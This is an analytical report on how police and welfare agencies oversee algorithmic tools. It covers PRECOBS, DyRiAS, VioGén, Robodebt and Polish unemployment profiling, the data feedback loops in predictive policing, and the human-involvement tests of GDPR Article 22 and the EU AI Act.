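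*Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021) describes the daily routine of predictive policing, based on three years of research with police in Germany and Switzerland. An officer loads the latest burglaries, runs the program and checks each alert. The screen marks missing data in yellow, trigger criteria in blue and anti-trigger criteria in magenta. For each accepted alert, the officer writes a memo with a map and suggested measures. The memo goes to a planning department and then to local stations, whose patrols are supposed to watch the area for about a week.

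The assessor's list therefore has at least three decision points: the operator accepts the alert, the station schedules a patrol, and the patrol drives to the assigned location. Each is a gate, because the process stops if the person responsible does not act.

The operators often knew things that the program's fields left out. One explained that someone who broke into an empty flat might have needed a place to sleep. Another described burglaries in which a former partner had taken back a television, and nothing else, after a separation. The program could treat such cases as ordinary burglaries and issue an alert, but the operators saw no risk of a near repeat and could reject it.

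### What Swiss users reported

Between April 2019 and February 2020, researchers held 25 interviews with 32 people from police forces and prison services in 14 of Switzerland's 26 cantons. Representatives of the three cantons that used PRECOBS said that it only supported planning and did not recommend any action, and that people always decided whether to send extra patrols. This is consistent with the memos that Egbert and Leese describe, in which the officer, not the program, adds the suggested measures.

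Two of the three representatives found the program's workings clearly understandable, while the third considered the algorithm not fully transparent. Operators can therefore differ in how well they can follow the same program.

Two of the three were also convinced that the program helped them achieve their goals. Most of the forces that had decided against it cited a lack of evidence that it worked and doubted it was worth the cost. No independent evaluation had settled the matter. Interviewees explained that it is hard to establish whether a tool has prevented a crime.

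The interviewees insisted that a person scrutinised every result. Almost all of them, including those who used other tools, expected to trust their gut feeling if an algorithm contradicted it. When it agreed with them, they valued it as support for a decision they had to justify to others. The researchers ask whether such a tool has any effect or only provides "pseudo-legitimation". If officers follow their own judgement in every disagreement, the tool changes no decisions but makes them look better justified.

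These answers describe how people thought they would behave. Police departments chose the interviewees, 71 per cent of whom held leading positions. In Green and Chen's experiments, people judged their own performance poorly when they used a score. An agency could check the Swiss officials' account by recording their assessments before they see the system's result.

### How often operators reject alerts

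Egbert and Leese found that operators accepted about 50 per cent of alerts in some police departments and up to 80 per cent in others. On these figures, operators did not simply follow the program.

The operators did not feel entirely free to reject alerts. Official instructions told them to reject an alert only if their additional knowledge clearly contradicted it, for example because the police had arrested the burglar but had not yet updated the database. Several operators thought it safer to accept a doubtful alert than to have to justify rejecting it if another burglary followed. Senior officers told them that rejecting alerts was fine, but some remained uncertain.

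Operators also rejected alerts they believed. One had 20 active alerts at once and far too few patrols, so he picked some at random and postponed the rest. More experienced operators changed the program's criteria until it produced fewer alerts. These changes make acceptance rates hard to compare. Suppose an operator receives 40 alerts and accepts 20, or 50 per cent. If stricter criteria had removed 15 of the rejected alerts, the operator would have accepted 20 out of 25, or 80 per cent, and sent patrols to the same places. An assessor should therefore record every change to the criteria along with the acceptance rate.

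When operators disagreed with the program, they often struggled to explain why. They cited experience or a gut feeling, which is hard to defend against a calculation. One department required a second person to discuss every alert. Another gave operators a checklist with questions such as whether the burglar had entered only a basement, whether anyone had seen the burglar, and whether it could have been an inside job. These measures make it easier to reject an alert for a good reason, but Egbert and Leese do not report how many rejections were correct.

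### What patrols do with a forecast

Patrols have to fit accepted alerts around their other work. Most of the patrol officers Egbert and Leese interviewed tried to visit the risk areas, but emergency calls came first, and on busy shifts nobody visited them. One interviewee described colleagues who welcomed an alert, put the map in a back pocket and forgot about it. The interviewee's force wanted to track its patrols but could not get permission.

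Preventing burglaries also brings officers little recognition. A senior officer compared three hours in a quiet residential area with three hours of traffic checks. The traffic patrol could return with three confiscated driving licences, while the residential patrol had no proof that it had prevented a burglary. A force that counts arrests and penalties therefore gives officers a reason to ignore the forecast, even if they trust the software.

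The forecast can still affect people inside the area. Patrol officers drove more slowly there and paid more attention to details. Some regarded cars with Eastern European number plates as suspicious. An alert can send officers who already hold such suspicions to a particular street, even though PRECOBS does not score individuals. Forces debated whether an alert alone could justify checking people, and one officer was clear that it could not.

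*The 'uberization of policing'?* (Sandhu and Fussey, 2020) reports similar resistance in the UK. It draws on interviews in 2017 and 2019 with 40 members of four large police organisations, including patrol officers, analysts and people who developed the software. A chief inspector who was developing a forecasting app argued that it would get officers to the right places, reduce unnecessary travel and let them interrupt crimes earlier. He compared this with the way Uber directs its drivers.

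His argument has some merit, because officers' own choices are not neutral. He pointed out that they like driving on main roads towards city centres and so miss risk areas in side streets. He proposed awarding points for visiting those areas and publishing the scores. Sandhu and Fussey also mention early studies that suggest minor offences fell modestly where police tried such software, but they consider the evidence too limited for a general conclusion.

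Many officers who had used the tools were sceptical. Some complained that the software predicted only what they already knew, such as that shoplifting would happen in shopping centres. Domestic violence specialists resented the idea that a machine could replace their expertise. A few officers intended to switch the tools off, or to leave them on for appearance's sake and patrol where they liked.

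These accounts are some evidence that operators do not simply follow automated advice, but they are weak evidence of effective control. Sandhu and Fussey found their interviewees through personal recommendations and did not measure how often officers ignored a forecast. An officer who ignores every forecast also rejects the correct ones, and may fall back on habits or prejudices that the software was supposed to reduce. The interviews suggest that an assessor should look for both automation bias and refusal to follow forecasts.

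### How patrols create the records that direct them

Police records show what people reported and what officers found and chose to record. Officers told Sandhu and Fussey that they might let someone off with a warning, in which case no offence appears in the data. One acknowledged that police disproportionately stop and search young black men, so a forecast based on those searches would direct officers towards young black men again. Another observed that "hotspots get hotter" when officers go to them.

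*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically how these loops arise. It distinguishes incidents that residents report to the police from incidents that officers discover because they are in the area. In its simplest model, the police have one officer and two districts. Each day a program sends the officer to one district, chosen at random with a probability equal to that district's share of past records. If the officer discovers a crime there, the program adds a record for that district.

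Suppose an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on a day in district A and an 11 per cent chance in district B. In proportion to crime, B should receive 11 patrols out of every 21, or 52.4 per cent. Even if the program starts with exactly that share, it does not keep it:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a crime on a visit | 10% | 11% |
| Patrol days out of 1,000 | 476 | 524 |
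| Crimes discovered | About 48 | About 58 |
| Share of new records | 45% | 55% |

The program counts the difference in crime twice, because B has slightly more crime per visit and also receives more visits. As records accumulate, B's share of patrols rises, which produces still more records for B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives all the patrols, although its crime rate is only one percentage point higher.

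The model also fails to find the right answer when the two districts have equal crime rates. The final division then depends on chance and on the program's initial records. If it started with one record for each district, every division of patrols from 0 to 100 per cent would be equally likely.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. The district with the most police records had 609, and a randomly chosen district had seven. Estimates based on public health data put daily drug use at 3.69 incidents in the first district and 2.36 in the second. The first district had 87 times as many records but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. It should have received 61 per cent of the patrols in proportion to drug use, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them.

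Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they do not depend on where the patrol went. If the model gives reports and discoveries equal weight, B's share in the example above settles at about 54 per cent, close to the correct 52.4. But this assumes that people in both districts are equally likely to report crime.

The risk of a feedback loop, in which patrols produce crime records that lead to more patrols, depends on the type of crime. The loop is probably weak for PRECOBS, which uses reported burglaries, because victims of burglary often call the police themselves. Patrols might even reduce the number of records in an area by deterring burglars. The risk is greater for drug offences, which police mostly discover by looking for them.

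### Correcting the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered incidents before the program uses them. The more often police visit a district, the larger the share of its incidents they discard. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but officers spend 90 days in one and 10 in the other and find one crime every ten days. They record nine crimes in the first district and one in the second. If the police discard 90 per cent of the first district's records and 10 per cent of the second's, the program receives an average of 0.9 records from each.

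Giving less weight to each record from a heavily patrolled district would serve the same purpose as discarding records, without losing data. Reports from residents need separate treatment, because discarding them too would introduce a new error. A police force can make these changes to the data without access to the program's code.

Ensign and colleagues tried the correction on PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime from the type, place and time of past incidents. Without the correction, the program's forecasts varied widely between simulations and did not settle at the correct rates. With it, they fluctuated around the correct rates but were still noisy.

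To use the correction, police would need records that show whether a resident reported each incident or an officer discovered it, and they would need to know how often patrols visited each district. The simulation used the program's forecasts to calculate how often patrols visited. If real officers ignore the forecasts and the force cannot track where they go, the correction will discard the wrong proportion of records.

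The correction also assumes that an officer who visits a district discovers crime at its true rate. If officers search people more readily in one district, they will record too much crime there on each visit, and adjusting for the number of visits will not remove that bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work in that case.

### Scoring partner violence with DyRiAS

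The Dynamic Risk Analysis System (DyRiAS) is an online questionnaire that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Police use it to identify threats early, ideally before anyone is hurt. The questionnaire has 39 items with risk scores from 0 to 5. The software combines them through at least 50 interacting rules into a total score and four other results.

DyRiAS uses rules that people wrote in advance, not machine learning, and the same answers should always give the same score. But the Swiss interviewees who used it knew nothing about how the software weighted or combined the items, and its calculations are too complex for a person to do by hand. It is therefore opaque but predictable, which is level 2 on Simmler and Frischknecht's scale of technical autonomy.

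Most users of risk assessment tools in the Swiss interviews nevertheless believed they could easily trace how the tools worked. They may have mistaken seeing the questions for seeing the calculation. An assessor who only asks operators whether they understand a system could therefore get the wrong answer. A better test is to give them two completed questionnaires that differ in one item and ask which will score higher and why.

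An agency can also test the program directly. If each item has six possible answers, changing one answer at a time in a single case takes 195 new runs. Because the rules interact, a change in one answer may matter only when another answer changes too, and testing every pair of changes takes another 18,525 runs. A supplier could automate these runs, but there are too many for an officer to enter by hand.

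Despite these limits, the police found such tools useful because a questionnaire gave an assessment a clear structure, reminded them of relevant facts and helped colleagues to use the same terms. Some liked having to justify each assessment, because it made them think harder about the case. All of them considered the tool's number or colour less important than the overall assessment, and none thought that rating should determine what the police did.

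The same interviews showed that political and media pressure after serious crimes had encouraged police forces to introduce risk assessment tools. A force under such pressure may find it hard to ignore a high score. At least five cantons had acquired DyRiAS, and some had since partly abandoned it.

### Who decides the risk level in VioGén

Spain's VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will suffer further violence. According to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current procedure, police had made more than 7.1 million risk assessments for over 831,500 women since 2007. This is an average of eight to nine per woman, because officers reassess the risk as a case develops.

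An officer from the National Police, the Civil Guard, or a regional or local force completes the form. Maspalomas24h, a local news site, reported in February 2026 that the local police of San Bartolomé de Tirajana, in the Canary Islands, have to apply the national risk protocol and train their officers to use it as conditions of joining the system.

VioGén's software converts the answers on a form into a risk level. San Martín Segura (2023) describes the form as an actuarial algorithm enclosed in a software application. Such an algorithm estimates risk statistically from a set of factors. The form is a fixed input, but some of the information behind it comes from elsewhere. Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), lists combining police, court and prison information among VioGén's purposes.

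The official guide to the earlier forms, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (2020), describes the result of an assessment as an estimate that helps the professional to decide, not a prediction of the future. But the 2025 order specifies the protective measures that police must take at each risk level, and Morondo Taramundi describes VioGén as a semi-automated system that both determines the risk and assigns the corresponding protection. An officer who leaves the level unchanged therefore also settles the minimum protection that the woman receives.

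Officers can change the risk level the software assigns, and The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that they learn to do so when the evidence warrants it. It also cites a *New York Times* finding that officers accepted the software's risk scores about 95 per cent of the time.

From 2019 until June 2025, the rules allowed officers to raise the level but not to lower it. This protects women from an officer who does not take a report seriously. It also means that officers may not have agreed with the level in all of the 95 per cent of cases where they accepted it, since an officer who considered it too high could not change it. The more worrying possibility is that officers accepted levels that were too low, and the acceptance rate cannot show how often that happened. To find out, the police would need assessments that officers made before seeing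 the score, and a record of what followed.

### What changed in the second version

Spain introduced a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024 and a new police protocol at the end of June 2025. According to the trade union confederation CCOO, the protocol removed the lowest of the five risk levels, "not appreciated", leaving low, medium, high and extreme. A woman with a very low score now receives at least the protection for the "low" level.

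A government statement from the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) lists further changes. The forms have new indicators, the developers recalibrated the algorithms, and more databases feed into the system. The official who described these changes said the recalibration reduced the risk of error. Spain in English (2025) adds that police must enter more detailed information about victims.

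More questions can capture facts that earlier forms missed, and more databases can reveal violence that a victim does not mention. Victoria Rosell, a judge and former government delegate on gender violence, told the *New York Times* that health and education records could make VioGén more accurate. But every new source adds entries that the officer did not make, so the police would need a record of where each entry came from and a procedure for correcting errors.

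The changes have not ended the criticism. *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) reported 111,166 active and supervised cases in September 2026. The following month, the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of the algorithms, complaining that only 1 per cent of active cases had a high or extreme rating (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*).

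That percentage is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the ratings are too low. Suppose police rate 1,000 of 100,000 women as high risk, and 1 per cent of those women suffer a serious attack, compared with 0.05 per cent of the other 99,000. The ratings separate the groups well, since the high-risk women face 20 times the risk of the others. Yet about 50 of the 60 attacks happen to women with lower ratings, because there are so many more of them. To judge the threshold, the government would need to know how many attacks extra protection could prevent and how many women the police could protect at the higher level.

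*Spain in English* reports that dozens of women whom VioGén had rated at low or no risk were later killed. This is compatible with the claim by Spain's interior ministry that VioGén helps overstretched police to protect women and reduce repeat violence. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the ministry was preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of murders and attempted murders. The next government will have to introduce it.

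### The three profiles

The table collects the assessments. Its grades for automation and technical autonomy use Simmler and Frischknecht's scales and apply to what the operator can see and do.

| | PRECOBS | DyRiAS | VioGén |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forecasts | Areas at risk of burglary | Severe violence by a partner | Further violence against a woman who has reported a partner |
| Level of automation | 2 for issuing an alert, because an operator must approve it; people plan the patrols | 1, because it gives a score and proposes no measures | 3 for the risk level, because it stands unless an officer changes it |
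| Technical autonomy | 1 or 2, because users disagree on whether it is opaque; new data, fixed rules | 2: opaque, with fixed rules | Probably 2: a statistical formula inside software, which developers revise between versions |
| Fixed inputs | Set details of each burglary | 39 scored items | A set form, longer since the latest version |
| Data sources | Officers who record burglaries | Mainly the person who completes the questionnaire | Police officers, courts, prisons and linked databases |
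| Evidence on operators | Accept 50 to 80 per cent of alerts; patrols may not act on them | Say that the score does not decide the case; nobody measured this | Accept about 95 per cent of scores |

None of the three systems has high technical autonomy, but the amount of influence their operators have varies greatly. VioGén's officers face the strongest default, and the system's result is tied most closely to what happens next. A PRECOBS operator can reject an alert, and a patrol can ignore one that the operator accepted.

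The evidence in the last row also varies in strength. The PRECOBS and VioGén figures measure how often operators accepted an output, and neither comes from a test with planted errors. The only evidence for DyRiAS is its users' own accounts.

### Which tools police have dropped or adopted

Forecasting burglaries and street crime has lost some of its early supporters. According to Sandhu and Fussey, Kent Police, whose trial of PredPol was one of the best known in the UK, did not renew its licence for the program. Los Angeles stopped using it in 2020, and its developer closed at the end of 2023. The UK government is still pursuing the idea, and in August 2025 it announced a plan for a real-time crime map of England and Wales, which it wants in operation by 2030.

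By contrast, Spain has extended VioGén to more local police forces and connected it to more databases. The Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática counted 26 municipalities with local police in the system at one training event in 2025.

Police also use platforms that search several of their databases at once. The German state of Hesse, for example, uses software from the American company Palantir. Such a platform may give no risk score and leave every decision to an investigator, but it can connect a suspect with a witness or an acquaintance through records that many officers made for other purposes. An assessment limited to risk scores would overlook such a platform.

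Police value these platforms because a search can quickly reveal a link that once took many separate queries to find. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that automated analysis could serve a legitimate purpose, but found that the laws of Hesse and Hamburg allowed it under overly broad conditions and so violated people's right to control the use of their personal data. The ruling left legislators free to permit such analysis under stricter conditions.

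### What the EU ban covers

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI systems to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. A program that labelled someone a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts would fall under the ban.

In the Act, the word "solely" refers to the basis of the prediction, whereas in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions it refers to whether a person takes part. A police officer's approval would therefore not make a prediction lawful if the prediction still rested only on a profile. The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

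This leaves considerable room for interpretation. A police force could add one weak fact to a detailed profile and argue that the prediction no longer rested solely on profiling. An assessor should ask whether the fact connects the person to a crime, and whether the prediction would change without it.

The ban does not generally cover forecasts about places, so a system such as PRECOBS can remain lawful even if its alerts lead officers to stop particular people. The ban is also unlikely to cover VioGén when an assessment starts from a woman's report of specific violence. Under the Act, AI systems that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim are high-risk, which brings other duties, including human oversight under Article 14.

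Police may use DyRiAS before a crime has occurred, which raises a different question, whether the program counts as AI. Its Swiss users are outside the EU, but a police force in a member state would have to settle this first. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If DyRiAS is such software, the ban does not apply to it, even though its users cannot follow how its 50 or more rules produce the score.

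## Assessing welfare and employment systems

A benefits agency's software can send out a demand for money by itself, whereas a burglary forecast has no effect until a patrol acts on it. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued such demands using a calculation that anyone could do by hand. In Poland, clerks had the final say on what help an unemployed person could apply for, but they almost always accepted the computer's result.

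### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from current and former benefit recipients. According to the Royal Commission into the scheme, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, it told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.

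Australian law bases the benefit on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when they correctly claimed benefit. Averaging the year's income assigns 1,000 dollars to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 without work. For simplicity, suppose also that the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200.

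| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit allowed on the averaged income | Not relevant, as the person claimed nothing | $200 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in total |

The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to 5,720 dollars, even though the person owes nothing. The two errors in the averaged income do not cancel out, because the software understates the person's income only in the months when they claimed no benefit.

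With the correct dates, the software would have assigned 2,000 dollars to each of the 13 working fortnights and found no debt. But employers supplied the figures for tax purposes and did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Even correct dates would not have helped people whose hours changed from week to week. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

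### Removing the staff checks

The department had matched its records with tax data for years, but previously a difference between the two was only a reason to open a file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, concentrating on the largest differences. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific payment details.

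Robodebt was meant to review 866,857 cases from its first three tax years. After the online system's full launch in September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as it had previously reviewed in a year. If 76 per cent of those notices led to an averaged debt, the proportion in the online phase up to January 2017, officers would have had 15,200 debts to check each week. At two hours per debt, this is full-time work for 800 people on a 38-hour week, and the expected savings depended on avoiding such work.

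The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told compliance officers to direct people to the website. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's complaint that staff could not check the automated results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied.

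This left the recipient as the only person who could stop a debt before the software raised it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the recipient was the switch, but one that was very hard to use. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and when people did not reply, the software averaged their earnings.

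Replying could also harm people. Some logged on and confirmed the employer's figure because it was their correct income for the year, but nobody warned them that the software would then spread it over fortnights in which they had not worked. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

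### Why the rule stayed in use

Robodebt's technical autonomy was level 1, the lowest on Simmler and Frischknecht's scale. The averaging rule always gave the same result for the same figures, did not learn and could not look for new data. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because its rules stayed in place until a person changed them. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not follow it, but an official who knew the rule could repeat it. The system's level of automation was 4 or 5, depending on whether the software notified an official of each debt.

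Murray and colleagues argue that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable. The department also had results from a pilot. In extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the Commission concludes from those results that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

The people who could have changed the rule also had legal warnings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed as before. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but continued to average everyone else's income. Tribunals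 corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts, according to *The Automated Welfare State* (Carney, 2023).

Robodebt therefore fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. It could produce the same calculation for someone who earned 26,000 dollars evenly over the year and someone who earned it in six months, although the law treated them differently. The tracing condition is less of a problem, because the Commission could establish who had received the warnings.

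In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It later refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion dollars in debts. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

An earlier robodebt class action settlement paid out about 112 million dollars in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the terms of a further settlement that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026: 475 million dollars in compensation, 13.5 million for legal costs and up to 60 million for administration. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average compensation is about 3,800 dollars. The lawyers administering the settlement expect to make fixed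 payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also recommended a body to audit such systems. Publishing the Robodebt rule would probably have helped, because an outside expert could have found the error with one example like the one above.

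### How Poland scored unemployed people

Polish job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to divide unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. People in the first profile, whom the ministry considered easiest to employ, mainly received job offers. Those in the second had access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in the third could not use any of the regular programmes, and the alternatives the law provided for them rarely existed in practice.

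Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, describe how the software calculated the score from answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from the person's registration, and a clerk entered the rest during an interview. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant that the ministry considered the person harder to employ. Out of a maximum of 155 points, a total above 22 put someone in the second profile and a total above 59 in the third.

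Some questions measured attitudes towards the state. A person who had registered mainly to get health insurance received four points, and four more for saying that they would not have registered if they had been insured some other way. Someone who had registered mainly for help finding work received none for that answer. An applicant with 54 points from the other questions could apply for the regular programmes if she said that she came for help finding work and would have registered anyway. If she said that she came for the insurance and would not otherwise have registered, her total would be 62 and she would lose access to those programmes.

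An unemployed person may have come to the employment office for two reasons, but the form accepted only one main reason. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) notes that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 set answers. Every woman also received one extra point, so a man with 59 points was in the second profile, while a woman who gave the same answers had 60 and was in the third.

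*Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the ministry had fitted the formula to assumptions it made in advance, so the cut-offs did not come from evidence about what help people needed. The ministry initially wanted 20 per cent of people in the first profile, 60 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. HIIG reports that the actual shares were 2, 65 and 33 per cent.

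The third profile's one advantage was that people in it kept their free health insurance without having to look for work or risk penalties, so someone too ill to work might have preferred it. An assessor therefore could not assume that clerks always helped people by moving them out of this profile.

### Why clerks seldom changed the profile

The ministry presented the score as advice that clerks could accept or refuse. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which clerks changed just under one result in 100. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the figure below 4 per cent. As in the SCHUFA case, the people who formally decided nearly always followed the score.

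Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider a result in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They had to justify rejecting the computer's profile, but not accepting it. The clerks had just interviewed the person, so a lack of contact with the case does not explain why they accepted the profiles.

The low override rate does not capture everything the clerks did. HIIG describes some offices where the computer effectively decided and others where the score was one part of a broader assessment. It also describes clerks who adjusted the profile to what the person wanted. A clerk could do this by choosing different answers during the interview, which would not count as an override.

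*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish clerks, argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected working conditions. It finds that policy, the organisation, the staff's professional role and the technology all affect whether clerks can oversee a system. This fits the reasons the clerks gave, because training them to resist automation bias would not have given them more time or protected them from a supervisor.

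Polish profiling was at level 2 for automation, because the clerk had to accept the proposed profile. Its technical autonomy was also at level 2 while the ministry kept the points secret. The formula only added up points and applied fixed weights and cut-offs, but clerks could not trace the result without seeing these. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, won a court case that forced the ministry to release the scoring rules. Anyone could then check a result by hand, which lowered the system's technical autonomy to level 1. Publication also let some applicants work out which answers to give.

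The scheme ended for other reasons. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used. The government abolished profiling in 2019. The ruling did not depend on whether clerks had exercised judgement, so it would have allowed parliament to authorise the same data and leave the clerks in the same position.

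### The missing evidence on newer systems

A search found no welfare or employment system in use in 2025 or 2026 with published figures on how its reviewers behave. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) objects to a program that calculates how much support elderly Australians receive, and calls for a person with the power to override it. Australia's disability insurance agency also uses automated assessments. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the minister distinguished them from Robodebt because staff could modify a person's plan. To test that claim, an assessor would need to know how often staff modify plans and what happens when they try.

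In Carney's 2023 account, Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument uses a statistical formula to estimate a person's risk of long-term unemployment and places them in a band that affects the help they receive. Caseworkers have little scope to override the band. A health professional can reassess someone who faces special barriers to work or whose circumstances have changed significantly, but this happens only in exceptional cases. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, by contrast, caseworkers use such tools for advice and make the final decision themselves.

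The instrument's automation is at about level 4 in ordinary cases, because the band has already taken effect when the caseworker receives it. Its technical autonomy is level 2. The formula is fixed between revisions, but its method is not transparent. These grades do not show whether giving caseworkers more discretion would improve the results, since caseworkers also misclassify people.

Carney points out that the effect of a wrong classification depends on how the classification is used. Jobseekers in a high-risk band may be offered voluntary training, or they may be placed in compulsory programmes under threat of losing benefit. A study of a similar tool in Flanders found that jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times as likely to be wrongly classed as high-risk. Depending on the country, that error might bring them extra help or extra penalties.

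Australia later reduced the instrument's influence without changing who could override it. The band used to determine how much the government paid the companies that helped each jobseeker, and some companies neglected people with complex needs. Now a person with a high-risk score but no other barriers can receive a basic service, and the company still earns the higher payment for finding them a job. Because the score determines less than it did, an error in it should do less damage.

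### Comparing the profiles

| | Robodebt, online phase | Polish profiling | Job Seeker Classification Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A debt | One of three profiles | A risk band |
| Level of automation | 4 or 5 | 2 | About 4 |
| Technical autonomy | 1 | 2, then 1 after publication | 2 |
| Fixed inputs | Income totals and the employer's dates | 24 questions with set answers | Set predictors of long-term unemployment |
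| Data sources | Many employers, through the tax office | The jobseeker, the clerk and registration records | The jobseeker's details, with a health assessment in exceptional cases |
| Evidence on operators | No official reviewed the debts | Clerks changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles | Little scope to override; no rate found |

All three systems score 1 or 2 for technical autonomy, as do PRECOBS, DyRiAS and, probably, VioGén. The score therefore cannot explain why PRECOBS operators rejected between 20 and 50 per cent of alerts while Polish clerks changed almost nothing. Both groups worried about having to justify disagreeing with the system. One likely reason for the difference is that accepting an alert created work for police patrols that were already too busy, whereas refusing a profile created work for the clerk who refused it. Staff shortages would therefore have encouraged police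 operators to reject alerts and clerks to accept profiles.

Spanish officers using VioGén accepted about 95 per cent of its scores, the closest match to the Polish figure. They could not lower a rating until June 2025, so Spain had to change a rule. Polish clerks could already choose any profile in principle, but they needed their job centres to give them time and assure them that a reasoned change would not count against them.

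In Robodebt, the fixed inputs produced the error, and removing staff allowed it to reach the recipient. Dispersed data made it worse, because employers had recorded the dates for a different purpose. Restoring officers' approval without giving them time or fortnightly figures would have led to the Polish result, because they would have approved debts they could not check. Simplifying the software would not have helped, because Robodebt already had the lowest possible grade for technical autonomy.

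## Judging whether human involvement meets the legal standard

Polish clerks could refuse the computer's profile but almost never did. The law has to classify such decisions as human or automated, and people have stronger rights against automated ones. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR makes this distinction, and the AI Act adds duties for those who build and use high-risk systems. The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 in February 2026.

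### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU interpreted this right as a prohibition, which applies even if the person never objects.

A benefits agency that lets software stop payments on its own therefore needs an exception. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. A claimant who depends on the money is hardly free to refuse consent, so a public agency will usually need a law that permits the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, the agency needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves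 a substantial public interest.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must still let the person affected ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. A law that permits automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

The legal effect of human involvement depends on whether it comes before or after the decision. If an official takes a real part in deciding, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the software decides and an official reconsiders the result on request, that review is a safeguard, but the decision is still solely automated. An agency's complaints team is therefore not proof that people make its decisions, because claimants reach that team only after the software has stopped their payments.

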